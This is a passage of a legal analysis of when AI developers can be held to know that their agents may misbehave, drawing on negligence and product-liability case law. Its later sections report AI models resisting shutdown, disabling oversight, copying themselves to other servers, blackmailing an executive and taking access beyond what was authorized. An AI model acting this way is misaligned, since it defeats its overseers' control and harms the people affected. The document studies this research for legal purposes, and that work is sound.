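In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether staff at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, had been negligent. Two men had minor operations there on 13 October 1947, and both were left paralyzed from the waist down. The spinal anesthetic came in sealed glass tubes. The senior anesthetist had started soaking the tubes in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep germs on the glass from reaching the needle, and his colleague Dr Graham did the same. Phenol leaked into the anesthetic through cracks too fine to see, and Graham injected the mixture into both men's spines.

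Graham knew that phenol in the spine would be very dangerous and that glass can crack, so he examined every tube. He did not know that liquid could seep through an invisible crack. A textbook by Professor Macintosh first drew the British profession's attention to that risk in 1951. The judges held that Graham had not been negligent, because competent anesthetists in 1947 did not know about the risk either. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". But he added that hospitals that kept soaking the tubes in phenol after the 1951 warning could not complain if a court found them negligent. He evidently thought one leading textbook was enough notice, though the court did not have to decide that.

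The two men's case was stronger than this suggests, because some other hospitals and the drug's manufacturer dyed the disinfectant a deep color so that a leak would show. American publications had mentioned coloring too. But Graham had never heard of the precaution, and the only British paper on soaking that the lawyers could find did not mention deep dye. Lord Justice Somervell thought it would be wrong to infer negligence just because some other hospitals used dye. He added that Graham would only have had to ask a nurse to use it, so he would surely have done so if he had known about it. This reasoning is less useful to an AI developer, which may leave out a safeguard because it costs money or slows the product down.

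*Roe* does help a developer whose agent gets past a check that everyone at the time thought adequate. Suppose the developer in the clinic case knew that agents sometimes gained unauthorized access and reviewed every login for signs of it, but the agent used the credential in a way no known method of review would have caught. That developer would be in much the same position as Graham, but a developer that knew about the danger and reviewed nothing would not be.

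*Crawford v Board of Governors of Charing Cross Hospital* (1953) was about a single article. In January 1950 *The Lancet* published a warning that keeping a patient's arm in a certain position during surgery could damage the nerves. Six months later an anesthetist who had not read it put a patient's arm in that position, and the patient lost the use of the arm. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because nobody can expect a doctor to read every article in the medical press, but the judges thought that ignoring a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

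A developer could cite *Crawford* if the only relevant paper had come out shortly before the developer released its system. The comparison is weaker for large developers, because they employ people who read and write AI safety research for a living, while the anesthetist was a working doctor who had to find time to read.

### What a manufacturer has to know

US courts expect more of manufacturers than English courts expected of those doctors. The leading example is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969, and at the end of a day he blew asbestos dust out of his nose by the handful. He and his colleagues believed that the dust dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then a cancer called mesothelioma, and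 he died before the trial. The manufacturers argued that the danger was not foreseeable until about 1968. By then the literature included the following:

- 1924: a doctor in England described asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years.
- 1934: the first reports appeared of US insulation workers with the disease.
- 1938: the US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions.
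- 1945: a survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases and called the work relatively safe.
- 1947: a conference of government industrial hygienists recommended a limit on asbestos dust in the air.
- 1965: the physician Irving Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half.

The manufacturers relied on the 1945 survey, but its reassuring findings gave them little protection because the survey also explained why it might have missed the danger. Ninety-five percent of the workers in it had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to show. The survey noted that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases, and it recommended ventilation and respirators. The manufacturers' own expert witness also agreed that knowledge of asbestosis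 was common in the 1930s.

Judge Wisdom wrote that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. It must keep up with scientific discoveries, and the law presumes that it knows what they show. More importantly, it must test its product and do research in proportion to the danger, and it may not wait for others to warn of a risk. None of the defendants had ever tested how their insulation affected the people installing it. The court upheld a verdict of about $79,000 for Borel's widow.

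The appeal judges in *Borel* decided only that the jury had enough evidence, so the case does not establish that the 1930s were the right date. The successful claim was for strict liability rather than negligence, but the court held that both had the same foreseeability requirement when the complaint was a missing warning. The jury found two of the six manufacturers strictly liable but not negligent for the same missing warning, a result the judges called puzzling but let stand.

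The court also relied on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a case about a polio vaccine that gave polio to roughly one recipient in a million. The manufacturer thought the risk was too small to matter. The judges held that it still had to warn people, because the possible harm was death or serious disability and recipients were entitled to decide for themselves. A developer could give its customers that choice by warning them that an agent might, very rarely, break into other systems. But this warning would not help the patient in the clinic case, who had no dealings with the agent and so no choice to make about using it.

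### When an industry has to act on what it knows

A different line of cases concerns employers in industries where everyone knew something about the danger. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), mineral oil soaked a factory worker's clothes every day, and he died of scrotal cancer. His employer knew the risk but did not warn the workforce or arrange regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick found the employer negligent and set out a test that the UK Supreme Court quoted in full in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

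Under that test, an employer may follow a general practice that has long caused no trouble, unless it is clearly bad in light of common sense or newer knowledge. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

Mr Justice Mustill applied the test to deafness in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984). According to the Irish legal website legalguide.ie, the plaintiffs were fitters and laborers from shipyards in northeast England, some of whom had started work in the 1930s. *Factory fit*, in Solicitors Journal, reports that Mustill held their employers should have acted from 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published the booklet *Noise and the Worker*. The men had lost much of their hearing by then,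 and they received compensation only for what they lost afterward.

By 1963, people already knew that shipyard work caused deafness. Mustill reasoned that people may regard a known risk as "an inescapable feature of the industry" until attitudes or technology change, and that employers are not liable for it until then. He thought a court should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow". The 1963 date does not apply to every deafness claim. In one that the solicitor Tony Walton described in *The Lawyer*, the judge heard expert evidence and put the defendant's date of knowledge at 1972.

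*Baker* was about knitting factories in the English Midlands, where the noise was lower, at 85 to 90 decibels. An official code of practice from 1972 set the limit at 90 but warned that this might not protect everybody. Tables from 1973 and a British Standard from 1976 let an employer, with some expert help, estimate how many workers would lose hearing at noise levels below the limit. The trial judge accepted that the risk was foreseeable but held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when stricter European rules became generally known in Britain. He allowed two more years to introduce protection. The Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months.

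The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two (Matrix Legal Support Service, *New Judgment*, 2011). Mrs Baker, who had started work in one of the factories at 15, lost a claim that the trial judge had valued at £5,000. According to Solicitors Journal, employers without special knowledge are liable at these noise levels from 1990.

A defendant can therefore know about a risk for years before a court requires it to do anything. To rely on *Baker*, an AI developer would need to have followed an official standard that dealt with unauthorized access by agents and set out what was acceptable. The 1972 code set a numerical limit that factory inspectors applied, so a general statement that companies should manage AI risks would not be enough.

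The trial judge in *Baker* would have held two of the companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, liable from 1985, earlier than the others, because by the beginning of 1983 they understood enough about the effect of noise below 90 decibels on hearing. He admitted that it was unattractive for companies with safety departments and medical officers to come off worse than those "who wallow in relative ignorance". Lord Mance disagreed with him because the two companies had no facts that the others lacked and had only taken the same published documents more seriously. Lord Mance would have kept the earlier date for companies whose extra resources or diligence produced fresh knowledge.

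Lord Mance did not have a majority on this point, so the trial judge's view stood. A developer that takes published warnings unusually seriously but does too little about them could therefore become liable sooner than its competitors. Unpublished test results would count against a developer even on Lord Mance's view, because they would give it new knowledge.

### The development-risks defense

Developers have a harder task under European product liability law than in negligence, where the injured person has to prove what the defendant should have known. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful. It can escape liability through the development-risks defense, but only by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it supplied the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

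Britain put the directive into its Consumer Protection Act 1987 with different wording, which referred to what a producer of similar products might have discovered. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), but explained that a court applying the defense looks at the most advanced knowledge anywhere, regardless of what the industry usually does or what the particular producer knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible.

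The judges left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Their adviser, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had given the example of a European producer, who would have to know about an American researcher's study in an international English-language journal, but not about similar work in a local Chinese-language journal that did not circulate outside Manchuria. Most AI safety research is in English and free online, so this limit would rarely help developers.

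Tesauro also thought that even one isolated expert opinion could make a risk foreseeable, because such opinions have sometimes turned out to be right. The judges agreed with him that industry practice does not matter, but they did not repeat his point about isolated opinions. If he was right, a developer could not use the defense merely because most experts had doubted that agents would behave this way.

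The most relevant decision for emergent behavior is the High Court's *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), which involved 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products. The medical profession knew that about one bag of blood in a hundred was infected, but for most of the period nobody could tell which ones, because scientists had not yet discovered the virus or had no test for it. Mr Justice Burton held the blood authorities liable. Under his ruling, a producer loses the defense once it knows, or should know from accessible information, that some of its products have a defect, even if it cannot find the defect in any particular one. According to Litigation Letter's summary, a producer that continues to produce after that point does so at its own risk.

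By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its agents occasionally take credentials could not excuse itself by saying it could not predict which run would go wrong. The comparison is inexact because an infected bag differs from a clean one, whereas every copy of a model is the same and misbehaves only in some circumstances. But that seems to make the developer's position worse, if anything, because the developer can study the defect in any copy.

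Other European courts had disagreed with one another about this. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court refused the defense to a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded because of a hairline crack, even though its factory carried out seven inspections. In 1999 an Amsterdam court ruled on a claim by someone who had caught HIV from donated blood. The blood had passed a screening test because the donor had only recently contracted the virus. The court found the blood defective but allowed the supplier the defense. Burton's ruling is hard to reconcile with the Dutch one.

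*Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000) shows that a producer can be liable for a defective product without being negligent. A boy was helping to fasten a sleeping bag to his baby brother's pushchair when an elastic strap sprang back and the buckle hit him in the eye. Nobody had reported a similar accident, and the Court of Appeal held that Mothercare had not been negligent but was still liable under the 1987 Act. Lord Justice Chadwick thought it irrelevant whether the producer knew, or ought to have known, of the hazard. The development-risks defense failed because a simple test of the strap would have revealed the problem.

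Lord Justice Pill also doubted in *Abouzaid* that a record of past accidents counts as scientific and technical knowledge. If he is right, the absence of earlier incidents would do little to help a developer under this defense. The main issue would be whether the tests available at the time could have exposed the behavior.

### The new EU directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces these rules for products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. The new directive expressly covers software, including software that people use over the internet, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

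Article 11 keeps the development-risks defense but extends the period over which knowledge counts. Under the 1985 directive, a court considers only what people could have known when the producer supplied the product. Article 11(1)(e) adds the time the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update the model until withdrawing it, so research published after release would also count. The article joins the two periods with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that its position at release is enough. The recitals mention only the period of control, which favors the reading that is stricter for manufacturers.

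Manufacturers can also defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product was still within the manufacturer's control. A developer therefore could not avoid liability by showing that its agent was harmless until a later update.

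Under Article 7 of the directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves, but this one leaves a developer little room to argue that no one is responsible for emergent behavior. If the agent already had the tendency at release, the patient could rely on an ordinary defect and would not need this provision.

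Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. In the clinic case, the patient could claim but the server company and the clinic could not. The patient would still have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that a defect is likely.

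Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but judges must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can. Article 18 lets states restrict the development-risks defense, which Finland and Luxembourg had excluded entirely under the 1985 directive. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, which keeps the 1987 Act.

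### Getting the science before a US jury

In the United States, a plaintiff usually needs expert witnesses to explain published science to a jury. In federal court, the judge first decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury may hear them. The Practising Law Institute, a legal education organization, groups the rule's requirements into qualifications, reliability, helpfulness and foundation. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

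Many courts once admitted scientific evidence only if its method was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court made general acceptance one consideration among several, including whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and the method's error rate. The Federal Judicial Center notes that Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, questioned whether these considerations would also apply to technical knowledge. The Court held in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) that judges must check technical experts for reliability too, which would include an engineer who testifies from experience with AI agents.

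*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is probably the best precedent for a developer that wants to exclude laboratory evidence. An electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony because the gap between the studies and the experts' conclusions was too great. A developer would make the same argument about experiments in which researchers put a model under pressure that no customer would create. The plaintiff would need an expert who could explain why the results carry over to ordinary use.

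Whether a court would admit testimony about a contested scientific prediction depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove with it. An expert who testifies that researchers had published a warning by a certain date, and that others in the field took it seriously, is describing the state of knowledge. The warning need not have been correct for that purpose, and the hearsay rule does not exclude a paper offered only to show that the developer had notice of the warning. A court would be less likely to admit an expert's estimate, based on theory alone, that this agent had a 5 percent chance of taking the credential, because nobody could check the figure or its error rate.

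Under *Daubert*, parties challenge shaky but admissible evidence through cross-examination and opposing witnesses, so disagreement among experts is not a reason to exclude either side. Judges are less willing to let experts tell the jury what a company must have been thinking, so the plaintiff would have to prove actual knowledge mainly through documents and employee testimony. State courts have their own rules, and in an older edition of its guide, the Practising Law Institute counted only nine states that had fully adopted the Supreme Court's approach.

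### Five factors for judging the AI record

The cases suggest five factors for deciding whether a piece of AI research put a developer on notice:

- Accessibility: whether a company in the developer's position could have found the work. A leading textbook or a government booklet plainly qualifies. Another company's private test results do not, unless the developer had seen them.
- Acceptance: how far other experts agreed. This matters in negligence, where one recent article may not be enough. It matters much less in European product liability, where courts look to the most advanced knowledge.
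- Specificity: whether the work described the danger closely enough to suggest a precaution. A paper showing that agents use credentials they find lying around suggests restricting credentials. A prediction that advanced AI will be hard to control suggests very little that a developer could do on a particular day.
- The defendant's expertise: what this developer knew or should have known, given its staff, its own tests and its role. A company that trains large models is closer to the manufacturers in *Borel* than to the anesthetist in *Crawford*, while a small firm that merely deploys an agent might not be.
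- Time to react: how long the developer had between the warning and the harm. The employers in *Baker* got two years to introduce hearing protection. A developer can restrict an agent's access or withdraw it far more quickly, even if a lasting fix requires new research.

Expertise is probably the most important factor because it affects the others. A developer that has seen the behavior in its own tests can hardly argue that outside research was obscure or disputed, and under *Borel* a manufacturer that ran no tests is no better off. The cases offer less guidance on whether a prediction alone is enough to give notice. In the asbestos, shipyard and transfusion cases, people were already getting sick or going deaf by the time the courts expected anyone to act, and in *Roe* the accident revealed the danger. Research on instrumental behavior, by contrast, began with theoretical arguments about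 systems that nobody had yet built.

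## Theoretical predictions of instrumental behavior

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted self-preserving and resource-seeking behavior in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which went online on 30 November 2007 and appeared in conference proceedings the following February. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on 3 March 2008, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. This behavior is close to the second description of the risk in the clinic case, an agent that exceeds its authorized access or interferes with attempts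 to stop it.

Omohundro's argument starts from a system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Inconsistent preferences would make it waste effort, like a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A system able to modify itself would remove such inconsistencies and come to resemble the perfectly rational agent of economics. A chess-playing robot wins no games once it is switched off, so almost any action that prevents this would serve its goal better than allowing it. More space, time, matter and energy help with nearly every goal. Omohundro added that such a system would treat barriers as problems to solve.

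Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. These aims include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom disliked calling them "drives" because an action can help with many goals without anyone having a drive to do it, as with filing a tax return.

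Both sides in a lawsuit could use the qualifications in Bostrom's 2012 paper. An agent has an instrumental reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future, and a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Agents without an easy way to acquire resources may find them not worth the effort, though a cloud-computing credential makes acquiring them very easy. The most useful point for the plaintiff is that one can predict which instrumental aims an agent will pursue but not the specific actions it will take. Courts make much the same distinction when they require the kind of harm to be foreseeable but not the exact manner in which it occurs, as in *Hughes*.

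Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the instrumental convergence thesis to argue, with many hedges, that catastrophe might be the default result of building a machine far more intelligent than people. The book made the thesis better known, but it also linked a fairly modest claim about intermediate goals to a much more contested one about human extinction.

### The off switch as a game

In 2016, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues) presented a mathematical model of the shutdown problem. In the model, a robot can carry out a plan without giving the human a chance to stop it, tell the human about the plan and wait, or switch itself off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but may be unsure what that is.

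Suppose the robot estimates a 70 percent chance that its plan is worth +10 to the human and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 on average, because a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it if it is good and stop it if it is bad. So the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone.

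Now suppose the robot is certain that the plan is worth 4 and expects the human to stop it by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is worth only 3.6, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot that is sure of its objective has an incentive to bypass the human unless the human never makes mistakes. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be sensible to ignore the toddler's attempts to press a big red button. Their analysis relied on assumptions that are usually unrealistic, so a follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), covered any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

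The off-switch paper is relevant to whether developers had notice of the problem for two reasons. First, one of its four authors, Pieter Abbeel, listed OpenAI as an affiliation, so at least one person connected with a future developer of AI agents had worked on the problem by November 2016. Second, the paper proposed a remedy, building systems that are uncertain about their objectives. A developer could fairly reply that this was a research direction and not something it could readily implement, since a language model has no explicit estimate of human welfare that an engineer could make less certain.

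### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, set out to show that these tendencies follow from the structure of many environments, without assuming that machines are like people. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible, with later rewards reduced by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent is patient.

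They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For each of many possible reward functions, one takes the best total reward the agent could collect starting from that state, subtracts the reward for the state itself (which it gets whatever it does), averages the results, and rescales:

POWER(state) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from the state − reward for the state itself)

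If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three permanent states to choose from, the power is 3/4.

In a small example, an agent that has finished a job can end up in one of four permanent states: shut down by its operator, writing reports, sorting mail or watching a server. The agent values long-term reward so heavily that only the final state affects its choice. If the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible reward functions. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, so in the other 18 the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown.

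The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and writing reports turns each of the 6 reward functions that favor shutdown into one that favors writing reports. Swapping with mail or the server works the same way, so every reward function that favors shutdown corresponds to three that favor avoiding it. Turner and colleagues proved this kind of result for any environment where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, subject to some technical conditions. They allowed for actions with random results, and by "most" they meant most rearrangements of any given reward function. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who survives can reach thousands of long-run outcomes, while a player who dies reaches only one, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

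The 18 out of 24 is a count of reward functions and does not mean that a real agent has a 75 percent chance of avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that developers do not choose reward functions at random, but thought it might still be hard to find one that gives no bad incentives. They also cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal and that they had not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. In one environment they constructed, the step that gave the agent more power was optimal only a third of the time, because it was a detour.

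The theorems are also stronger on shutdown than on resources. It was only a conjecture that farsighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and the paper states that nobody yet formally understood when power-seeking takes power from other agents. The patient's lawyers could therefore cite a proof, under its assumptions, about the agent preventing shutdown, but not about it taking another company's servers.

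### From optimal agents to trained ones

The most damaging criticism of the theorems came from Turner, who added a note in May 2023 to the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier presentation of the work, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems assume an agent that finds the best way to maximize its reward function, but in practice, reward is mostly a signal that the training process uses to adjust the model. A model rewarded for closing customer complaints may have learned to close complaints, to satisfy customers, or just to write the kind of message that tends to come before a closed complaint.

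In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner endorsed the view that counting arguments give almost no evidence that models will scheme, meaning deceive people while working toward hidden goals. Such arguments infer how likely a model is to behave a certain way from how many possible goals would lead to that behavior. Treating 18 out of 24 as a probability is the same mistake.

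A developer's lawyers would certainly quote Turner's note, but it criticizes one mathematical argument for the prediction, and an agent could still resist shutdown for reasons the theorems do not capture. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). That paper considers decision-makers that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing some setting can redirect their choices toward different outcomes. If more outcomes are available to an agent that keeps running, more of the settings will lead it to keep running. This covers many learned systems, but the result is still about most settings, not the particular ones a developer deliberately picks.

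Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind addressed training more directly in 2023. They assumed that a trained agent ends up with some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. Many goals can fit the same rewards but lead to different actions in a new situation. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent facing a new choice between shutting down and continuing is likely to avoid shutdown. Their result is closer to a prediction about real products than Turner's theorem, but it still requires the agent to have a goal and pursue it competently.

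In 2022, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and two colleagues argued informally that deep learning, the method behind current models, could produce models that learn to exploit mistakes in how people grade them, acquire broad goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power in pursuit of those goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites their paper for the related idea that more training should encourage models to find out what the grader scores highly and supply it, because doing so earns high reward under almost any reward function. This applies the instrumental convergence argument to what training rewards.

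*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from population genetics to predict which behaviors will spread in a particular training run. In its simplest form, the equation relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. In a toy simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait that had no effect on reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. A trait that never appeared could not spread.

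*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a large language model. In each training batch, a behavior gains strength in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better than average it scores. Taking a stray credential would therefore gain as much strength if it appeared in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 as if it appeared in 5 percent with an advantage of 0.1. A behavior that never appears gains nothing, however well it would have scored. The report found that frequency multiplied by advantage predicted changes in behavior more accurately than the starting frequency alone.

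This work came out in November 2026, too late to count as notice for any product released earlier that year, but it matters for later ones. Omohundro's argument was about AI systems in general, but these equations use two numbers that a developer can measure in its own model during training. A court that followed *Borel*, where manufacturers had a duty to test their products, might expect a developer to measure both numbers.

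### Philosophical objections

Philosophers have mostly challenged the inference that an agent will do something because it would be useful. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one may look more useful to people. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

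Gallow finds three biases in the choices of Sia, an agent with random desires. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are more certain. This effect can be small. In one illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent. Another is that Sia is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later, which is close to Turner's result but is not the same as self-preservation. For example, if a safe option ends the game and surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, Sia is more likely to play the round.

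The third bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or switch to new desires that will certainly pick the first prize. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two outcomes instead of being limited to one. If the values of all three outcomes are random in the same way, keeping the desires is best two times out of three. Gallow, a critic of the thesis, accepts that this might make such an agent unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires. This supports part of the prediction that matters here, though only for an imaginary agent with random desires.

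Other philosophers reject even that part. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. This is a good point about what rationality requires, but it gives developers limited reassurance, since an agent may protect its goals even if rationality does not require it to. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and finds the existing accounts inadequate.

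Gallow's approach also exposes a weakness in the counting, because the size of the imbalance in favor of staying on depends on how the outcomes are divided. If reward functions in the example with four end states could distinguish between shutting down in the morning, in the afternoon and at midnight, there would be six end states, three of them shutdowns. Shutting down would then be best for half of the reward functions instead of a quarter. Still, a running agent can usually bring about many more outcomes than a stopped one, so the imbalance may well remain when outcomes are divided more finely.

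Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too. Language models also seem to understand such limits. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors for research. This shows the model could describe the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent does in the middle of a long task.

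Thorstad mainly attacks the third claim, while the clinic case needs only a modest version of the second. An agent can take spare capacity from a stranger's servers without coming close to disempowering humanity. Thorstad also writes that training can leave a system with somewhat mistaken goals and that people may fail to notice. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad considers such examples far too minor to support fears of catastrophe, but a much smaller failure could still injure a patient.

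### Whether disagreement defeats notice

A developer could easily show that experts disagreed. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that people at early lectures stood up, red in the face, to object. *The Fantasies Around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, dismissed Omohundro's argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the psychologist Steven Pinker were among those who attributed fears of power-seeking machines to treating AI as if it were human. Nielsen (2025), in a talk on why informed people disagree so strongly about existential risk, observed that many find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

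Most of this disagreement is about superintelligence and extinction, so it does not show that reasonable developers doubted the smaller risk of self-preserving or resource-seeking behavior. Disagreement about that smaller risk would normally affect how likely the behavior seemed and therefore how much precaution was reasonable. Under *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, a defendant has to consider a real risk even if it is small, and an engineer who knows that half the field expects a problem can hardly call it far-fetched. European product liability is stricter if Advocate General Tesauro was right that one isolated expert opinion can be enough to make a risk foreseeable.

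Disagreement could defeat notice if the prediction was so marginal at the relevant date that a reasonable developer would not have come across it or taken it seriously. That was probably true for most software companies in 2008, when the argument appeared in one conference paper about machines that did not exist. A large AI developer would find this much harder to argue after 2016, and harder still after 2022 and 2023, when people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were writing about the problem.

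The developer has a better argument, which is that the theory covers only "sufficiently advanced" agents. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom specified how capable an agent had to be, and Turner and colleagues expressly made no claim about when power-seeking would become plausible in large AI systems. In 2023, a developer could have accepted the whole theory and still reasonably believed that it did not yet apply to its own product, which perhaps lost track of its task after twenty minutes. To show that this belief had become unreasonable by the date of release, the patient would need evidence of what comparable models were already doing.

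## Controlled experiments on self-preserving and resource-seeking behavior

By 2023, researchers were testing language models for instrumental behavior, at first in text adventures. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark had AI agents play 134 interactive text games and counted how often they deceived, harmed or gained power over other characters. Agents trained to maximize their score tended to become more harmful and more power-seeking. This fitted the theory, but gaining power in a fictional game is very different from taking computing capacity on someone's servers.

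In December 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave models software tools and more realistic situations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critical review from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how the researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve that goal at all costs. The model then learned that its developers wanted something else, and it had a chance to get around them. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism, and some tried to copy themselves to another server before a scheduled shutdown. Apollo reported scheming by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

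Telling a model to succeed at all costs limits what these tests can prove. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) classes them as evidence of capability (what a model can do), not propensity (what it tends to do when nobody pushes it). The tests still help the patient in the clinic case, because Apollo's results made it harder for a developer to argue that a leading model was too weak for the theory to apply.

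### Threats of replacement and shutdown

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025. *Agentic Misalignment* put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down and replace it. In the main version, the model also had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Over 100 runs per model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 80 percent and GPT-4o 15 percent.

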